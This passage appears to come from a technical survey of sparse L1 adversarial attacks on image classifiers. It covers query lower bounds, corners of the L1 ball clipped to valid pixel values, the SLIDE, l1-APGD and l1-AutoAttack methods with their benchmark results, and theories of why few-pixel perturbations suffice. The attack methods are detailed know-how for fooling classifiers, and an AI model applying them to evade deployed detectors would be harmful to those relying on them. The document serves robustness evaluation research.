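Suppose the class is an L2 ball around x and the attacker wants to guarantee a cost within a factor of 1 + η of the minimum. Each query that keeps its class vouches only for a cap of the sphere around its own direction. For η = 1, the cap extends 60 degrees to each side. If the caps leave some direction uncovered, a flat cut through the class in that direction could create an exit at less than half the cost without changing any answer the attacker has received. The caps must therefore cover the whole sphere, and Nelson and colleagues show that this takes at least

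$$\left(\frac{(1+\eta)^2}{(1+\eta)^2-1}\right)^{(d-2)/2}$$

queries in the worst case. Even for η = 1, which allows the attacker to pay twice the minimum, the bound for 3,072 coordinates is $(4/3)^{1535}$, a number with 192 digits.

For L2, testing only the 2d axis directions gives an attacker a much weaker guarantee: the perturbation found is within a factor of √d of the minimum size, or about 55 for the small colour image. For L∞, the factor is d. Getting within any fixed factor below 2 of the L∞ minimum also takes exponentially many queries in the worst case. For Lp with p below 1, the 2d corners are enough again, because those balls lie inside the L1 ball and share its corners.

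These lower bounds apply to attackers who see only labels and want a guarantee that covers every convex class. They do not show that an L2 attack on a particular classifier must be slow.

### Entering a convex class

Let x be the origin again, but let the wrong class be a disc of radius 0.5 centred at (1, 1), with everything outside it in the correct class. The L1 ball is a diamond, and it first touches the disc when the budget reaches 1.293, at (0.646, 0.646), the middle of the diamond's upper right edge. The corners lie on the axes, and every point on the axes is at least 1 from the disc's centre, so no corner enters the disc at any budget. The crossing claim therefore fails at every budget of 1.293 or more, and the first-contact claim fails as well.

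This example changes only two coordinates, but in higher dimensions the best perturbation can change every coordinate. Let x be an all-black image with 3,072 coordinates, and let the wrong class be all images within an L2 distance of 27.7 (half of √3,072) of the all-white image. As the L1 ball around x grows, it first touches this class at a uniform grey image, with every coordinate at 0.5 and an L1 norm of 1,536. An attacker who changes fewer than 2,304 coordinates, three quarters of the total, cannot enter the class however large the changes, so the sparse-optimum claim fails too.

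A targeted attack must move an image into the region of a particular wrong class. If that region is an intersection of half-spaces, the attack has to satisfy all of its conditions at once, whereas violating one condition is enough to leave such a region. Suppose a linear classifier scores an image as 0.6 − x₁ for cat, 0.5 − x₂ for dog and 0 for fox, and the image has x₁ = x₂ = 0. Raising x₁ slightly above 0.1 changes the label from cat to dog. To change it to fox, the attacker must raise x₁ above 0.6 and x₂ above 0.5, so changing one coordinate is not enough.

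The ball can still first touch a convex wrong class at a corner. If the disc of radius 0.5 is centred at (1, 0) instead, first contact is at the corner (0.5, 0). The first-contact claim therefore holds here, but the crossing claim fails because the corner leaves the disc once the budget passes 1.5.

When an anomaly detector accepts everything inside a sphere, an intruder starts outside this region of normal behaviour and has to get in, so testing corners may find nothing. Nelson and colleagues adapt a randomised method by Bertsimas and Vempala that starts from one known point in the target class. To test whether the class contains a point of cost C or less, the method samples points from the class by a random walk. If no sample meets that limit, it cuts the region through the average of the samples and keeps the side that contains the part within cost C, if there is one. Each cut removes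 at least a third of the volume with high probability, so the method soon finds a point within cost C or concludes that there is almost certainly none.

The method takes $d^5$ queries, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ for the small colour image. It works for any convex cost, so the L1 norm has no special advantage when the wrong class is convex.

| Cost | Correct class convex | Wrong class convex |
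|---|---|---|
| Lp with p below 1 | test 2d corners | generally hard |
| L1 | test 2d corners | about $d^5$ queries |
| L2 | exponentially many queries | about $d^5$ queries |

L1 is the only cost function in the table with a polynomial search in both cases, so an attacker who does not know which class is convex can run both.

### Which way the boundary has to curve

The attacker does best at a corner when the boundary curves around x, because moving away from the corner along the surface of the ball leads deeper into the correct class. When the wrong class bulges towards x, the ball may meet the bulge in the middle of a face.

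The proof works without full convexity, as long as the correct class has no gaps along any segment that trades one coordinate for another at constant L1 norm. Consider a perturbation of L1 norm C that crosses the boundary and changes at least two coordinates. The attacker can shrink one of these changes and grow the other by the same amount, in either direction, until one of them reaches zero. If the correct class has no gaps along this segment, at least one end must also be in the wrong class, and that end changes one coordinate fewer. Repeating the step leads to a corner. For example, if the margin is (1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂), the correct class consists of two separate quadrants and is not convex, but corners still touch the boundary first, at an L1 norm of 1.

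A slight curve in the wrong direction does not necessarily displace the corner either. Suppose the margin is

$$m = 1.2 - 3\delta_1 - 2\delta_2 - \kappa\,\delta_1\delta_2,$$

where a positive κ means that the two changes reinforce each other. Moving a little of the budget from the first coordinate to the second loses 1 per unit because of the difference in weights and gains κε per unit from the interaction. The corner therefore remains optimal as long as κε is at most 1. It reaches the boundary at a budget of 0.4, so κ can be as large as 2.5 before splitting the budget helps. With κ = 5, the best split is about 0.293 and 0.093, which lowers the required budget only to 0.386. If the two weights were equal, any positive κ would favour splitting.

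If two convex classes together fill the whole space, the boundary between them must be flat. A two-class classifier with a curved boundary can therefore satisfy the condition of Lemma 4 for attacks in at most one direction. If the lemma guarantees that some perturbation of minimum L1 norm out of class A changes only one coordinate, it does not guarantee the same for class B.

The classes of most trained classifiers are convex in neither direction. A network may classify two very different kinds of picture as cats but assign blends of them to another class, which leaves a gap in the cat class. With such a classifier, a corner that changes class is still a successful attack, and its L1 norm is still an upper bound on the distance. But if all 6,144 corners keep their class, a perturbation that changes two coordinates may still succeed at the same L1 norm or a smaller one. Dropping directions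 in multi-line search is also no longer justified, because a direction that is safe at norm 1 may be unsafe at 0.8. Whether corners still work well depends on how sharply the classifier's boundary curves near the image, which researchers have to measure, and on how much the weights of the most sensitive coordinates differ.

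## How the limits on pixel values change the corners

CIFAR-10 is a standard dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 3,072 coordinates per image. Researchers commonly test L1 attacks on it with a budget of ε = 12. At that budget, none of the L1 ball's 6,144 corners gives a valid image, so the guarantees for flat boundaries and convex classes, which depend on those corners, don't apply directly to images.

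Croce and Hein note that the limits matter most for L1. The limits remove every corner of the L1 ball but only a small part of the L∞ ball. The usual L∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03, and most coordinates can change by that much in either direction without passing a limit.

### The corners of the allowed set

The valid images form the image box, and the attacker can use only the part of the L1 ball that lies inside it. This is the allowed set:

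$$S = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_1 \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ 0 \le x_i + \delta_i \le 1 \text{ for every } i\}.$$

The allowed set is convex and has flat sides, so it has corners of its own. We can describe them using each coordinate's room, which is the distance it can move in a given direction before it hits 0 or 1. A coordinate at 0.9 has a room of 0.1 upwards and 0.9 downwards.

A perturbation that uses the whole L1 budget is a corner of the allowed set exactly when at most one of the pixel values it changes ends up strictly between 0 and 1. If two of them did, the attacker could shift a little of the budget from one to the other, in either direction, and stay within the allowed set. The original perturbation would lie strictly between the two results, so it wouldn't be a corner.

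A corner can use less than the full budget only if every coordinate of the altered image is 0 or 1, because any other coordinate could still move slightly in both directions. With a budget of 12, this almost never happens for a photograph.

For an image with three coordinates, x = (0.9, 0.2, 0.5), and a budget of 0.5, two of the six corners of the L1 ball lie outside the box because they would raise the first coordinate to 1.4 or lower the second to −0.3. Restricting the ball to the box removes these two corners and creates eight new ones. Of the resulting 12 corners, four change one coordinate, six change two and two change all three.

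The earlier guarantees still hold with these corners in place of the old ones. A linear function reaches its maximum at one of them, and if any allowed perturbation moves the input out of a convex class, one of these corners does too.

However, the new corners are less sparse and more numerous than the old ones. For an all-black CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 12, a corner that uses the whole budget raises 12 coordinates from 0 to 1, and there are about 1.4 × 10³³ ways to choose them. A convex class can contain all the corners but one, so an attacker who sees only labels can no longer confirm that every allowed perturbation stays in the class by testing 6,144 points, as multi-line search does.

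### Filling coordinates in order of slope

An attacker who can compute gradients can find a good corner much faster. White-box attacks usually increase a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the correct class. Let $g_i$ be the slope of the loss along coordinate i, and assume for now that the loss is linear. For a linear classifier, the loss can be the negative of the margin, so increasing the loss reduces the margin by the same amount.

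Croce and Hein prove that the following rule gives the best perturbation in the allowed set:

1. Sort the coordinates by the absolute value of their slopes, largest first.
2. Move the first coordinate in the direction that raises the loss until it reaches 0 or 1.
3. Do the same with the next coordinate, and so on, until the budget runs out. The last coordinate gets whatever is left.

The rule works because each unit of budget used on coordinate i adds $|g_i|$ to the gain, regardless of how much the attacker has already used there. Using budget on a flatter coordinate while a steeper one still has room therefore produces a smaller gain. In the example, the gradient is (5, −3, 2).

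| Coordinate | Value | Slope | Room | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 5 | 0.1 | +0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | +0.2 | 0.4 |

The total gain is 1.5. Without limits, the attacker would spend the whole budget on the first coordinate and gain 2.5.

The limits also change the distance to a flat boundary. If the margin is 1.2, the formula for the plain ball gives an L1 distance of 1.2/5 = 0.24. With the limits, the attacker has to move the first two coordinates to their limits and the third by 0.05, which makes the distance 0.35. If the margin is above 2.1, no budget is large enough to reach the boundary, because moving all three coordinates to their limits gains only 2.1.

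### How many coordinates the best step changes

With a budget of 12, the best perturbation for a linear loss must change at least 12 coordinates. To estimate the typical number, Croce and Hein consider a random image whose coordinates are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Whichever way the gradient points, the room of each coordinate is then also uniform between 0 and 1. The number of changed coordinates is the number of uniform draws $U_1, U_2, \dots$ that it takes for their sum to reach ε, and its expected value is

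$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta^*\|_0 = \sum_{m=0}^{d-1} P(U_1 + \dots + U_m < \varepsilon).$$

For ε = 12 and 3,072 coordinates, this is about 24.67, slightly more than 2ε. The average room is one half, so a budget of 12 fills about 24 coordinates. The extra two thirds of a coordinate come from the last one, which usually uses only part of its room.

Croce and Hein also prove a simple lower bound for budgets up to (d − 1)/2. The sum of m draws cannot exceed m, so the terms with m up to ε all equal 1. The sum is also symmetric around m/2, so the terms with m between ε and 2ε are at least one half. Together these terms give

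$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta^*\|_0 \ge \frac{\lfloor 3\varepsilon \rfloor + 1}{2},$$

or 18.5 for a budget of 12. The running text of the conference paper prints −1 in place of +1, but the proof supports +1, and the workshop version by Croce and Hein has the plus sign too.

In real images, the number of coordinates that a given L1 budget can push to their limits depends on how close the most sensitive coordinates already are to those limits. If they are all at 0.5, a budget of 12 pushes 24 coordinates to their limits. If they are all at 0.9 and the attacker wants to raise them, the same budget pushes 120.

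Even so, 25 coordinates are less than 1% of a CIFAR-10 image, so the optimal perturbation for a linear loss on a typical image is still sparse, although it changes more than one coordinate. The pixel limits also weaken the attack only modestly. With the 3,072 normally distributed weights from earlier, the best corner of the plain ball lowers the margin by 3.73ε on average. With uniform room and a budget of 12, the attacker must spread the budget over roughly the 25 largest weights. Their average size is about 3.0, so the margin falls by about 3.0ε, four fifths as much.

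### Why L0 and L1 budgets favour different coordinates

A small change to a coordinate uses as much of an L0 budget as a large one, so an attacker with a linear loss should move each chosen coordinate all the way to its limit. The gain from a coordinate is then its absolute slope times the distance to that limit. Under an L1 budget, the amount used is the distance moved, so the absolute slope alone determines which coordinate to change first.

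In the example, the two rankings are exact opposites.

| Coordinate | Absolute slope | Slope × room | Rank under L1 | Rank under L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | first | third |
| 2 | 3 | 0.6 | second | second |
| 3 | 2 | 1.0 | third | first |

An attacker who may change only one coordinate should raise the third from 0.5 to 1. The first coordinate has the steepest slope but is almost at its limit. An L1 attacker still starts with the first coordinate, because such a small change uses little of the L1 budget.

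The L1 solution for a linear classifier also solves the L0 problem when pixel values have no limits, but it may not when they do. Suppose the attacker needs a gain of 0.9. The change with the smallest L1 norm raises the first coordinate by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.133, for a norm of 0.233. Raising only the third coordinate, by 0.45, achieves the same gain by changing one coordinate instead of two, but the L1 norm is almost twice as large.

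Dividing each change by the available room fixes this mismatch. If $r_i$ is the room in the direction of the change, the sum of $|\delta_i|/r_i$ is the convex envelope of the L0 count on the image box, for the same reason that the L1 norm is the envelope of that count on the L∞ ball of radius 1. Minimising this sum for a linear loss favours coordinates where slope times room is large, and in the example it selects the third coordinate alone. The sum equals the L1 norm only if every changed coordinate starts at one end of its range and moves towards the other.

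### SLIDE and the cost of clipping

A neural network's gradient changes as the input changes, so one filling step is not a complete attack. Projected gradient descent (PGD) instead alternates between a step that raises the loss and a projection, which moves the result to the nearest point of the allowed set in L2 distance. Progress is slow even when each step changes 25 coordinates.

To speed this up, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proposed Sparse L1 Descent (SLIDE) in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. In each iteration, SLIDE selects the 1% of coordinates with the largest absolute slopes, which is about 31 coordinates for a CIFAR-10 image. It moves them all by the same amount, each in the direction of its slope's sign, and then projects the perturbation onto the L1 ball.

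Tramèr and Boneh moved many coordinates at once for efficiency. Croce and Hein think the image box partly justifies this, since the best step inside the box also changes many coordinates. But the best percentage of coordinates to change depends on the classifier. They tried five values between 0.1% and 10% on 12 CIFAR-10 models, and 1% worked best for eight models, 3% for three and 0.1% for one.

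Another weakness of SLIDE is that it first projects onto the plain L1 ball and only then clips each coordinate to between 0 and 1. The projection shrinks every change by the same amount λ and sets changes smaller than λ to zero, with λ just large enough to bring the total size of the changes down to ε.

Suppose a step takes the perturbation in the example to (0.7, −0.5, 0.3). Projecting it onto the ball, with λ = 0.35, gives (0.35, −0.15, 0). The first coordinate has only 0.1 of room, so clipping reduces the perturbation to (0.1, −0.15, 0). Its L1 norm is now 0.25, which is half the budget.

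The exact projection applies the limits before it settles λ. If $v_i$ is the proposed change to coordinate i, the projected change has the same sign and the size

$$|\delta_i| = \min\{\max(|v_i| - \lambda,\, 0),\; r_i\}.$$

If clipping alone brings the total within the budget, λ is 0. Otherwise, λ is the value at which the sizes add up to ε. In the example, λ = 0.1 gives (0.1, −0.2, 0.2), which happens to be the best perturbation in the allowed set. Its gain is 1.5, compared with 0.95 for the two-step result.

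Croce and Hein prove that the two-step result never has a larger L1 norm than the exact projection, and that its norm is strictly smaller whenever clipping removes something and the exact projection uses the whole budget. They describe part of the allowed set as hidden from the attack. The corners are especially hard to reach because most of their changed coordinates sit at a limit. The two-step method can land on such a corner only if the projection onto the ball happens to put those coordinates exactly at their limits.

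In a simulation with random images, the two-step method landed far inside the L1 ball when steps changed fewer than 50 coordinates, while the exact projection stayed on the surface. SLIDE's 31 coordinates fall in this range, but the simulated steps were as large as the whole budget. Clipping can waste at most the length of the step. Croce and Hein ran SLIDE with steps of 3.06 at a budget of 12, so each step could waste at most about a quarter of the budget. On real networks, the exact projection improved SLIDE only slightly.

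The better projection takes almost no extra computation. Like the projection onto the plain ball, it sorts the coordinates once, and its running time grows as d log d. As Croce and Hein acknowledge, Wang and colleagues had derived the form of the solution in 2019, but they gave no algorithm for computing it. Shirian and colleagues find λ by repeated halving instead of sorting, and use the same formula for caps tighter than the image box.

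### How l1-APGD works

Croce and Hein use the exact projection in l1-APGD, a form of PGD that automatically sets the step sizes and the number of coordinates to move.

1. It starts with a step size equal to the whole budget and moves a fifth of all coordinates at once, or 614 in a CIFAR-10 image.
2. In each iteration, it moves the coordinates with the largest absolute slopes by equal amounts and applies the exact projection. It keeps a record of the perturbation with the highest loss so far.
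3. After every 4% of the iterations, it resets the number of coordinates to move to two thirds of the number that the best perturbation changes.
4. At the same checkpoints, it compares this number with the previous one. If the number has fallen by no more than 5%, the attack divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of ε/10. If the number has fallen further, the attack restores the full step size and restarts from the best perturbation.

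The early steps of the attack change many coordinates, and the later ones adjust a smaller set. Towards the end of a run, the steps change about 2ε coordinates on average, as predicted for a linear loss, although no rule in the attack sets that number and it varies between models.

A stronger version of l1-APGD also shrinks the ball during the run. The first 30% of the iterations use a ball of radius 3ε, the next 30% use radius 2ε and the last 40% use radius ε, always within the image box. At each change of radius, the attack projects the perturbation onto the smaller set and continues from there.

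Croce and Hein use the larger L1 balls because the perturbations with the highest loss probably lie on low-dimensional faces of the allowed set, where an attack confined to that set may need many iterations to find them. These perturbations lie in the interior of a larger ball, so the attack can approach them more freely.

In the plain L1 ball, perturbations on a low-dimensional face change few coordinates. In the allowed set, the face's dimension depends instead on how many changed coordinates stop short of 0 or 1. If a perturbation uses the whole budget and has m such coordinates, with m at least 1, it lies inside a face of dimension m − 1, no matter how many other coordinates have reached 0 or 1. For a linear loss, the filling rule always gives a perturbation with m at most 1.

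For networks, the remark is a conjecture, and some later measurements do not fit its extreme form, in which the best perturbation is a corner. In one set of runs, Shirian and colleagues applied l1-APGD to an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with budgets of at most 4. The largest change to any coordinate had a median of only 0.31. Their measure of effective support, which equals the number of changed coordinates when all changes are the same size, had a median of 37. The filling rule would change about nine coordinates at a budget of 4, moving most of them to 0 or 1. The perturbations were therefore sparse but probably not close to corners. They also may not have had the highest possible loss.

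### Results against earlier attacks

Croce and Hein compared l1-APGD with five earlier white-box attacks on 12 CIFAR-10 models. Each attack had 100 iterations per image, except EAD, which had 900. The table shows the robust accuracy of five of the models on 1,000 test images at ε = 12, where lower numbers mean a stronger attack. B&B is an attack by Brendel and colleagues that follows the decision boundary.

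| Model | No attack | SLIDE | B&B | l1-APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained against L1 attacks | 87.1% | 66.6% | 62.4% | 61.3% |
| trained against L1, L2 and L∞ attacks | 82.1% | 53.2% | 50.7% | 49.7% |
| trained against L2 attacks | 89.1% | 32.3% | 35.2% | 27.1% |
| trained against L∞ attacks | 88.7% | 14.2% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| defence that masks gradients | 79.4% | 33.3% | 72.6% | 41.4% |

l1-APGD reduced robust accuracy more than any of the five other attacks on 11 of the 12 models. The exception was the gradient-masking defence by Xiao and colleagues, in the last row. On the other 11, robust accuracy was 1.4 to 11.7 percentage points lower under l1-APGD than under SLIDE. The model in the first row was trained with l1-APGD, which may have made it slightly more robust to that attack.

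The exact projection accounts for only part of the improvement. On the two models whose progress over time Croce and Hein plotted, l1-APGD outperformed 100 iterations of SLIDE in 25 iterations, and the version with shrinking balls did even better. SLIDE with the exact projection still did worse than l1-APGD. Adapting the number of coordinates and the step size therefore seems to matter more than avoiding wasted budget.

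l1-APGD's lead over B&B, the best earlier attack, also narrows with more computation. With repeated runs, B&B and a combination of two l1-APGD variants both reduced accuracy to 24.2% on the model trained against L2 attacks. On the model trained against L1 attacks, B&B did slightly better, reducing accuracy to 59.9%, compared with 60.3% for the combination.

### l1-AutoAttack

No single attack was best on every model, so Croce and Hein combined four into l1-AutoAttack. An image counts as robust only if all four fail.

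| Component | How it searches | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| l1-APGD with cross-entropy loss | lowers the probability of the correct class | 5 runs of 100 iterations |
| l1-APGD with a targeted loss | pushes the image towards chosen wrong classes | 5 runs of 100 iterations |
| FAB, targeted | minimises the size of the perturbation | 9 runs of 100 iterations |
| l1-Square Attack | tries random square patches and reads the scores | 5,000 queries |

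All settings are fixed, so users do not have to tune the attack for each model. l1-Square Attack uses no gradients, so it provides a check on gradient masking. The limits on pixel values also affected its design. Croce and Hein multiply each candidate perturbation by three and then apply the exact projection, which makes the result sparser and the attack stronger. Creating squares on the surface of the L1 ball and clipping them worked poorly.

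The defence by Xiao and colleagues shows why it helps to combine attacks. Its robust accuracy was 32.2% and 33.4% under the two versions of l1-APGD, 78.6% under FAB and 20.2% under l1-Square Attack, but 16.9% under all four together, so the attacks that follow gradients found perturbations that the random search missed. Xu and Yang had reported a robust accuracy of 59.6% for their defence, and l1-AutoAttack reduced it to 7.6%.

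Croce and Hein also compared l1-AutoAttack with the combined results of five other attacks, which together had more than twice its computational budget. At ε = 12, l1-AutoAttack left a lower robust accuracy on seven of the 12 models, the same on one, and a higher one on four, by at most 0.7 points.

### Standing in 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 version of AttackBench, an independent ranking, Cinà and colleagues score an attack by how closely its results over all budgets match the best perturbation that any tested attack found for each image. An attack that always finds the best one scores 100. On CIFAR-10, PDPGD, a MinNorm attack, came first among the L1 attacks with 93.2, and l1-APGD came second with 90.9. On ImageNet, l1-APGD led by 98.0 to 97.3. It took about three times as long as PDPGD, partly because a FixedBudget attack has to search for the smallest budget at which it succeeds.

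The ranking also depends on the software. The version of l1-APGD in ART, a popular library, scored only about 26 on CIFAR-10. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to a setting that makes the attack start five times at each budget instead of once, so it runs out of queries before it can try smaller budgets.

Shirian and colleagues still used l1-APGD and SLIDE as reference attacks in 2026. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 4, a single run of l1-APGD succeeded on 96.0% of correctly classified images, and a single run of SLIDE succeeded on 90.8%. On 1,000 of these images, the full l1-AutoAttack succeeded on 98.5%, l1-APGD alone on 96.2%, and FMN-L1, a minimum-norm attack, on 95.7%.

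The order was different for ViT-B/16, a transformer-based image classifier. On ImageNet with a budget of 20, l1-APGD succeeded on 63.5% of 800 images, SLIDE on 71.1% and FMN-L1 on 76.0%. FMN-L1 therefore found successful perturbations for at least 100 images on which l1-APGD failed.

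## Why a few coordinates can be enough in deep networks

In many deep networks, the scores are piecewise linear in the input. Most image classifiers use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If everything else in the network is a weighted sum, the scores are linear over any region of inputs that switch on the same ReLUs. A network with t ReLUs has at most $2^t$ such regions. Each is an intersection of half-spaces, and within it the boundary between any two classes is flat.

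### Flat pieces that do not make a flat boundary

The flat-boundary theorem covers one such piece, not the whole boundary. For example, take a classifier with two coordinates and the margin

$$\text{margin} = 1 - x_1 - x_2 + |x_1 - x_2|.$$

Two ReLUs can compute the absolute value, because |t| = ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). The margin equals 1 minus twice the smaller coordinate, so the classifier is wrong only when both coordinates exceed 0.5.

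At x = (0.1, 0), the margin is 1, with a slope of 0 along the first coordinate and −2 along the second. If the boundary were flat, raising the second coordinate by 0.5 would reach it. But once that coordinate passes 0.1, the slopes swap, and raising it further leaves the margin at 0.8. To reach the boundary, the attacker has to raise the first coordinate by 0.4 and the second by 0.5, so no corner of the L1 ball succeeds at any budget. The convex-class lemma doesn't help, because the convex class here is not the one the lemma requires to be convex.

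The theorem applies to a network if the growing L1 ball stays inside one linear region until it reaches the decision boundary. SparseFool and LSDAT make a similar assumption, that the decision boundary is roughly flat near the image.

Showing that k coordinates are enough means showing that a successful perturbation lies on a face with k corners of some L1 ball. That ball could be much larger than the smallest one that touches the decision boundary.

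### Reaching another cell with one or two coordinates

*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019) studies how many coordinates an attacker must change to reach a chosen class, with no limit on the size of the changes. It starts with m hyperplanes that divide the input space into cells, each of which may have a class label. For each hyperplane, a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant is positive on one side and negative on the other. The signs of these m expressions identify the cell.

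Raising one coordinate by 1 changes the m expressions by fixed amounts, which form that coordinate's column. By their Theorem 1, the attacker can reach a target cell by changing at most k coordinates if some combination of at most k columns has the target cell's signs. This is because moving the input in the direction given by that combination's coefficients changes each expression in proportion to the distance moved, so all of them eventually take the target signs.

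Suppose two expressions have the values 5 and −4, and the target cell needs the first to be negative and the second positive. The first coordinate's column is (2, 1) and the second's is (1, 3). Changing either coordinate alone cannot reach the target, because it moves both expressions in the same direction. Lowering the first coordinate and raising the second by the same amount t changes the expressions by −t and 2t, which reaches the target once t exceeds 5. The smallest change in L1 norm that reaches the target cell's boundary is −3.8 in the first coordinate and 2.6 in the second. Neither of these changes is possible for pixels between 0 and 1.

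An attacker who changes only one coordinate needs a column with exactly the right signs. If the signs are random and balanced, $m$ hyperplanes give $2^m$ equally likely patterns, so Shamir and colleagues estimate that the input needs about $2^m$ coordinates, or about a million for 20 hyperplanes. Among $2^{20}$ random columns, the chance that a given pattern appears is 63%, or 86% if the attacker can lower a coordinate as well as raise it.

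Two coordinates need a far smaller input because the attacker can choose both the pair and the ratio of the two changes. As the ratio varies, the signs of the expressions flip one at a time, and each pair reaches 2m patterns. An input with 250 coordinates has 31,125 pairs, which reach 1.25 million patterns if we count repeats. Only 1.05 million patterns exist. In general, the estimate is that d must exceed about

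$$\sqrt{2^m/m},$$

which is 229 for m = 20. Counting triples the same way gives about 27.

This estimate is heuristic because it treats the pairs as independent, although all 249 pairs that include a given coordinate share two patterns. In a random example with 250 coordinates, the pairs covered about 35% of the patterns, compared with 70% if they had been independent. At that size, this method therefore reaches a given cell only about a third of the time. Coverage rises quickly towards 100% as the number of coordinates grows.

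### As many coordinates as classes

For networks, let m be the number of classes. Shamir and colleagues describe a procedure that gives an image x the same scores as any chosen image y while changing only about m coordinates:

1. Draw a straight line from x to y. The network's scores along this line trace a path made of straight segments.
2. Choose any m coordinates of x and freeze the rest. Within a linear region, an m-by-m matrix describes how these coordinates affect the m scores. If the matrix is invertible, exactly one direction of change moves the scores along the path.
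3. Move in that direction until a ReLU switches or the path turns, then recompute the direction and continue.
4. Stop when the scores equal those of y. The network now assigns the altered image to y's class.

The procedure may take thousands of steps, but it keeps changing the same coordinates, so the L0 count doesn't grow. The argument fails for L1 and L2, where the steps can add up to a large norm.

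The procedure can fail in three ways. First, the matrix may not be invertible. Shamir and colleagues dismiss this because a random matrix is singular with probability zero, but a network's matrices are not arbitrary. If fewer than m units are active in some layer, the matrix is singular whatever the weights are. Second, the procedure can get stuck at a region's edge, when the matrix on each side sends it back to the other. One extra coordinate gets around this, which is why the final count is m + 1. Third, the steps may shrink too quickly for the procedure to reach its destination, and the paper leaves open whether this can always be avoided.

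The analysis also assumes infinitely precise numbers and inputs without limits, so Shamir and colleagues warn that it does not apply directly to images.

They tested the procedure on MNIST digits with a small ReLU network that had one hidden layer of 256 units and 95.72% accuracy. They gave an image of a 7 the scores of each of the other nine digits by changing only the 11 pixels that vary most across the training images, but found no solution with 10 pixels. Many of the 1,000 randomised runs failed to converge, and the procedure did not keep pixel values within the valid range.

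Matching all ten scores is much harder than causing a mistake, which only requires one wrong class to score higher than the correct one. Ordinary attacks may therefore need fewer than 11 coordinates.

### The dimpled manifold

The 2019 argument does not explain why natural images lie so close to the decision boundary. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) offer an explanation in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, using L2 distance instead. Natural images lie near a surface, or manifold, with perhaps a tenth or a hundredth as many dimensions as the input space. In their account, training first pulls the boundary close to this surface, then bends the boundary into shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. The shortest path across the boundary is then roughly perpendicular to the surface, so it leads away from natural images.

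For a ResNet50 network trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further, as the account predicts. However, the distance was already small before training began.

A typical direction perpendicular to the boundary changes every coordinate a little, by about 0.018 of the perturbation's length each for 3,072 coordinates, so L2 perturbations tend to be dense. The L1 solution can still be sparse. If the boundary is flat, has the normally distributed weights used earlier, and lies at L2 distance r, it can be reached by changing one coordinate by about 15r. That change has an L1 norm of about 15r, compared with about 44r for the L2 solution.

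The one-coordinate change has a smaller L1 norm than the L2 solution but 15 times its L2 norm, and it runs almost entirely parallel to the boundary. Dimples in the boundary that hardly affect the L2 solution may therefore determine whether the one-coordinate change crosses it.

The two accounts also differ on adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed images. The 2019 paper predicts that this training has no effect on whether sparse adversarial examples exist, provided changes can be arbitrarily large. In the 2021 account, training deepens the dimples and moves the boundary farther away. Both can be true, because a more distant boundary can require larger changes without requiring changes to more coordinates.

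### Most of a cube is near any large part of it

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, derive a sparse result that does keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. It applies to any classifier, whatever the shape of its boundary. Consider a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the image box, and draw a random image from that class. With probability at least

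$$1 - 2U e^{-k^2/d},$$

the classifier either already misclassifies the image or would do so after a change to at most k coordinates. U is the highest density of the class's images anywhere in the box. It equals 1 if the images are spread uniformly over the whole box and rises as they become more concentrated.

The proof uses measure concentration, the fact that almost every point in a high-dimensional box is close to any set that fills half of the volume. Suppose the 3,072 coordinates are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and a classifier labels an image "bright" if its coordinates sum to more than 1,536 (a mean above 0.5) and "dark" otherwise. The sum averages 1,536 with a standard deviation of only 16. A typical image's sum is about 12.8 from the threshold, so changing 13 well-chosen coordinates is enough to switch its label.

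For a fixed probability, k grows in proportion to √d. If ten classes divide the box equally and each fills its share uniformly, U is 10. With 3,072 coordinates, the theorem then guarantees success on half of a class's images with 107 changes and on 99% with 153, but it gives no guarantee for 95 changes or fewer.

Real image classes are probably far more concentrated. If every coordinate stays within one half of its range, U is at least $2^{3072}$, and the guarantee applies only when more than 2,558 coordinates can change, or 83% of the image. If the images lie exactly on a lower-dimensional surface, U is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. Shafahi and colleagues suggest first adding a little random noise to every pixel, which makes U finite. But the combined perturbation changes every pixel, so it is no longer sparse.

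They also use U to explain why CIFAR-10 classifiers were much easier to fool than classifiers of MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, although the inputs have nearly the same number of coordinates. Neighbouring pixels are more strongly correlated in the digits, so their classes are more concentrated. These tests measured perturbations in L2, so they do not directly support the sparse theorem.

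### Few coordinates without a corner

| | Shamir and colleagues (2019) | Shafahi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates changed | number of classes plus one | order of √d |
| With 3,072 coordinates and ten classes | 11 | 153 for 99% of images, if U = 10 |
| Pixel values | unlimited | between 0 and 1 |
| Class reached | any chosen class | some other class |
| Classifier | piecewise linear network | any |
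| Status | argument with gaps | theorem with a strong assumption about the images |

Neither result implies that the nearest misclassified point in L1 distance is a corner. Shamir's procedure accepts almost any set of coordinates and lets their values change as much as necessary, so it does not search for a perturbation with a small L1 norm. The sparse theorem limits how many coordinates change but not the total size of the changes.

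In the brightness example, every coordinate has the same weight. A perturbation that changes 13 coordinates has an L1 norm of about 12.8, and so does one that changes nearly all 3,072 by about 0.004 each. Minimizing the L1 norm therefore need not produce a sparse perturbation. In the two-coordinate network, the smallest successful perturbation under both L1 and L0 changes two coordinates. No corner of the L1 ball succeeds, because a corner changes only one coordinate.

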